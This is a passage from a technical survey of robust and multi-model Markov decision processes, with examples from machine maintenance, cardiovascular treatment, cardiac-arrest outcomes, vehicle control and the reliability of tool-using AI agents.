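The nominal performance that a robust policy gives up also depends on the uncertainty set, as in Goyal and Grand-Clement's comparison of factor sets and s-rectangular sets. Bertuccelli and How (2008), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes Using Sigma Point Sampling*, varied the size of the set for a machine that earns $100 per period while it runs. The robust policy paid for preventive maintenance only when the set was smaller than 65% of its full size.

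Bertuccelli and How say the switch occurs because the outcome of maintenance has become too uncertain. But in the model they describe, only the outcome of repairing a broken machine is uncertain, and less reliable repairs should make preventing breakdowns more worthwhile. The example shows how abruptly a policy can change with the size of the uncertainty set, but it is a poor guide to maintenance decisions.

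### Two risk models for the same patients

In medicine, the uncertainty often comes from conflicting published studies. Steimle and coauthors proposed the multi-model MDP to handle this. The analyst lists several complete models, gives each a weight, and looks for the single policy with the best weighted average value. Their case study is on preventive treatment for blood pressure and cholesterol, where two well-known models give conflicting estimates of cardiovascular risk.

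For patients with type 2 diabetes from age 54, a doctor decides each year whether to start any of six types of drug. The drugs reduce the risk of heart disease and stroke, but their side effects lower quality of life. The two risk models come from the Framingham Heart Study and from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA). The value is the number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) before the first heart attack or stroke, where a year in full health counts as 1.

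The table shows the gain for 1,000 women compared with no treatment. A policy's regret in a model is the difference between its value and the best possible value in that model.

| Policy | Gain if ACC/AHA is right | Gain if Framingham is right | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for ACC/AHA | 205 | 1,401 | 269 |
| Best for Framingham | −155 | 1,670 | 361 |
| Equal weights | 148 | 1,464 | 206 |

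A worst-case analysis would choose the policy that is best under the Framingham model. Women who follow this policy have fewer total QALYs under Framingham than under the ACC/AHA model, so Framingham is the worst case, and no other policy does better there. But if the ACC/AHA model is right, this policy is worse than no treatment. It probably starts many women on drugs whose side effects outweigh their small benefit.

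The guarantee is valid, but the worst case is the model in which patients are sicker, so how much a treatment helps in the other model does not affect the choice. Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem because regret compares each policy with the best achievable result in the same model. Of the three policies in the table, the one with equal weights has the smallest maximum regret.

Averaged over the two models, however, the equal-weights policy gains only 3 more QALYs per 1,000 women than the policy that is best under the ACC/AHA model. The models differ less for men. Even the Framingham policy gains 562 of a possible 696 QALYs per 1,000 men if the ACC/AHA model is right.

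In the case study, finding out which model is right would also gain at most 132 QALYs per 1,000 women and 28 per 1,000 men. A funding body could use these figures to decide whether to pay for another study of cardiovascular risk in women. But the figures do not rank the individual parameters, so researchers could not use them to decide which risk factor to measure.

#### When averaging the models is enough

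Finding the best single policy for several models is NP-hard. Even with 4 states, 4 actions and 4 decision times, there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, deterministic policies. In *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues search this space by fixing one action at a time and discarding any partial policy that cannot beat the best complete policy found so far. With a limit of five minutes per problem, this search solved 409 of 480 randomly generated maintenance problems, while two methods built on a general-purpose solver solved 50.

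A much simpler approach is to average the models' transition probabilities and solve the resulting ordinary MDP. Steimle and colleagues found that this is often nearly optimal when the models are similar. In the group with the most similar models, a probability with a mean of 0.10 had a standard deviation of about 0.03 across models. The general-purpose solver started from the averaged model's policy, and its solutions were within 2% of the optimum on average for every problem size in this group.

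The full calculation gained more when the models differed more. The choice of objective also mattered more, because policies that maximised the weighted average, the worst case or a percentile differed increasingly in value. The models in these tests came from a probability distribution rather than real maintenance records, so the 2% figure may not carry over to other problems.

### Confidence in a recommended treatment

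Health economists commonly use probabilistic sensitivity analysis, in which they repeatedly draw all the uncertain parameters at random and record how the recommendation changes. Modelling guidelines recommend it, but Chen, Ayer and Chhatwal (2015) noted in *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models* that it is difficult when a model contains a sequence of decisions. The standard method compares every option in every draw, but with sequential decisions every possible sequence is an option, and there are typically trillions of them (Chen, Ayer and Chhatwal, 2017, *Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models*). Most studies that use MDPs therefore do not report a level of confidence in the recommended policy.

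*Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models* offers two methods. The first varies one parameter at a time and ranks the parameters by how sensitive the model is to each. The second varies all parameters together to estimate overall confidence in the policy that is optimal for the nominal values. A policy acceptability curve then plots this confidence against stakeholders' willingness to accept that policy.

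In the machine example, if every recovery probability in the two ranges is equally likely, the first repair, which is optimal for the nominal values, is better in 57% of draws, as before. But an operator may accept the second-best repair if the difference is small. When a = 0.10, the first repair's failure probability is at most half a percentage point above the second's in 72% of draws, and at most one point above it in 88%.

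These percentages show that the first repair, which the robust policy rejects, is rarely much worse than the second. A comparison of worst cases leaves this out. The percentages depend on the assumed distributions, however, and are not worst-case guarantees.

### Probabilities from a learned predictor

Many medical models now use machine learning to predict each patient's transition probabilities from features such as age and sex, instead of using one table for all patients. A Markov chain with these probabilities then gives life expectancy or cost. Analysts usually study such models by simulating many patients, but this can miss the worst case.

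*Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (Maaz and Chan, 2025) computes the exact best and worst values over all patients in a specified group, such as everyone under 18 or over 65. All the probabilities depend on the same features, so the set of possible transition probabilities is generally not rectangular, and the exact problem contains products of unknown probabilities and unknown values. A general solver can handle such products but is slow without narrow ranges for the variables.

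Maaz and Chan therefore first find the lowest and highest value of each predictor output over the group, and convert these into ranges for the transition probabilities and rewards. They then bound the value of each state. For example, if every reward is between 0 and 100 and the discount factor is 0.97, no state can be worth more than 100/0.03, or about 3,333. They tighten these bounds using the ranges for the transition probabilities. Finally, the solver searches for the exact optimum within all these ranges.

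In tests with decision trees of depth 8, the average time fell from 665 seconds to 1.7. Almost all of the gain came from the simple bound on the values, without which the solver took about 150 times as long. Leaving out the tightening step made no noticeable difference. Neural networks were harder, and the solver alone could not handle even a network with five hidden neurons within the time limit. The new method solved every test with one hidden layer but often ran out of time with two layers of 20 neurons.

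Maaz and Chan applied the method to a model of survival after cardiac arrest outside hospital, using data on 22,017 cases in Canada. A decision tree predicts a patient's condition at discharge from age, sex, the circumstances of the arrest and the time to defibrillation. A Markov chain with 20 states then models the patient's later years. The chain's value is the net monetary benefit, which combines health gains and costs into one amount.

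The best-case benefit was about 50% higher for men than for women. The calculation was fairly easy in this case because only the starting distribution came from the predictor. The later transition probabilities and rewards were fixed, so the value of each starting condition was known.

The result is an exact bound that covers differences between patients, but it does not rank the parameters. The method treats the decision tree as correct, so the bound does not cover errors in the tree's predictions. If the tree underestimates the risk of death for some group of women, their true benefit may lie outside the computed range. To cover such errors, the analyst would have to add an uncertainty set around the predictions. The best case describes only the most favourable combination of features, so the 50% difference may not hold for average patients.

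### Guarantees for vehicles

In the vehicle and drone experiments described earlier, the intervals came from simulated samples. Control engineers also use intervals when they know the distribution of the random disturbances exactly, because they divide a continuous space into cells and each interval has to cover the transition probabilities from every position in a cell.

*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses such an interval MDP to guarantee a minimum probability that a system completes its task safely. In the paper's running example, a car with noisy steering has to reach a target area without entering forbidden ones. The engineer might require a probability of 0.9 and would also like to keep the control effort low.

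An ordinary robust policy fixes one steering angle and speed for each cell, which leaves no room to save energy. Riccardi and colleagues instead let each action in the interval MDP stand for a small range of steering angles and speeds. The probability intervals must cover every choice in this range and every position in the cell, so in effect the adversary makes the remaining choice. The guarantee therefore holds for any choice in the range, and a second program can pick the one with the lowest cost while the car is driving. If that program fails to find a solution, the car can use any permitted choice without losing the guarantee.

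Wider ranges of permitted choices make the intervals wider and lower the guaranteed probability. In their experiments, Riccardi and colleagues obtained better control performance than a standard interval method, with a slightly weaker guarantee. Their worst-case bound is useful only if the assumed disturbance distribution is right. For the car, that distribution is part of the problem statement and does not come from driving data. The method also does not identify which part of the model limits the guarantee.

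### Reliability of AI agents

An AI agent built on a language model works in steps: it plans, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result, and possibly tries again. Developers usually report the share of tasks that the agent completes, but this is not enough to predict how reliable it would be with twice as many steps, or how much a backup tool would help. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that estimates such quantities by fitting a Markov chain to records of the agent's runs, called traces.

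TraceToChain first describes each step by features such as the type of tool and any error code. It groups similar steps into states and adds two final states, success and failure. It then counts the transitions between states and adds one imaginary observation of every possible transition, so that no probability is zero. With m intermediate states, the estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

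(count of i → j + 1) / (visits to i + m + 2).

Two checks test whether a Markov chain is a reasonable description of a set of traces. One compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps before success. The other tests whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. The second check is essential because the first can miss this dependence. In 15 simulated sets of traces that had it, the first check failed to detect it, while the second rejected the Markov chain every time.

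#### The effect of a local change

Once the chain is fitted, the usual equations give the probability of success within any number of steps. The program estimates the effect of a small change in the transition probabilities using the derivative from the visits rule.

Suppose an agent moves from planning to a tool call with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. After a tool call, it succeeds with probability 0.5, returns to planning with probability 0.4, and fails with probability 0.1. Its overall chance of success is 70.3%. With a backup tool, the agent would return to planning in half of the cases where it now fails after a tool call. The agent makes an average of 1.41 tool calls per task, so using the derivative, we estimate that its chance of success would rise by 1.41 × 0.05 × 0.703, or 4.9 percentage points. The exact increase is 5.3 points.

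*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also gives a guaranteed limit on the effect of a change, but in this example the limit is 26 points, which is too loose to be very useful. The derivatives are more helpful because a developer can use them to rank possible changes and choose which to test on a full benchmark.

#### From intervals to a worst case

TraceToChain attaches a 95% interval to every probability. In its examples, the median width for transitions between intermediate states was about 0.11, and the widest interval was 0.34. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the intervals to show how uncertain the estimates are but does not compute a worst case over them.

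The methods for interval MDPs would apply directly. If every probability in the example above could be wrong by up to 0.055, the chance of moving from planning to a tool call would fall to 0.845 in the worst case, and the probabilities of success, return and failure after a tool call would be 0.445, 0.40 and 0.155. The agent's guaranteed chance of success would then be 57% instead of the nominal 70%. Even this figure would not hold with 95% confidence, because the intervals were not set to keep their combined chance of error within 5%.

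#### The held-out test

The main test used seven sets of 400 simulated runs, modelled on agent designs such as ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. TraceToChain fitted a chain to half of each set and predicted what share of the other half would succeed within each number of steps up to 50. The largest error in any set was 0.053, and the median of the seven sets' largest errors was 0.048.

Chance alone would produce errors of about this size. With 200 test runs and a success rate near 50%, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.035, and the fitted chain has its own sampling error. The program therefore recovered the chains about as well as the amount of data allowed.

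But the simulated traces were generated by Markov chains, so the test could not show whether actual agents behave like one. The program has not yet been tested on raw traces from SWE-bench, where agents fix real software problems, or τ-bench, where they use tools while talking to a simulated customer. Testing it on either would first require a consistent way to describe each step.

Differences in difficulty between tasks could be a serious problem there. Suppose an agent always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest. A single chain fitted to all its runs would give every attempt a 70% chance of success, and so a 0.7⁵, or 17%, chance of solving a task five times in a row. The true figure is 70%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests using such a gap as a warning that repeated attempts are not independent. An interval around the pooled 70% would not help, because it describes neither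 the easy tasks nor the hard ones.
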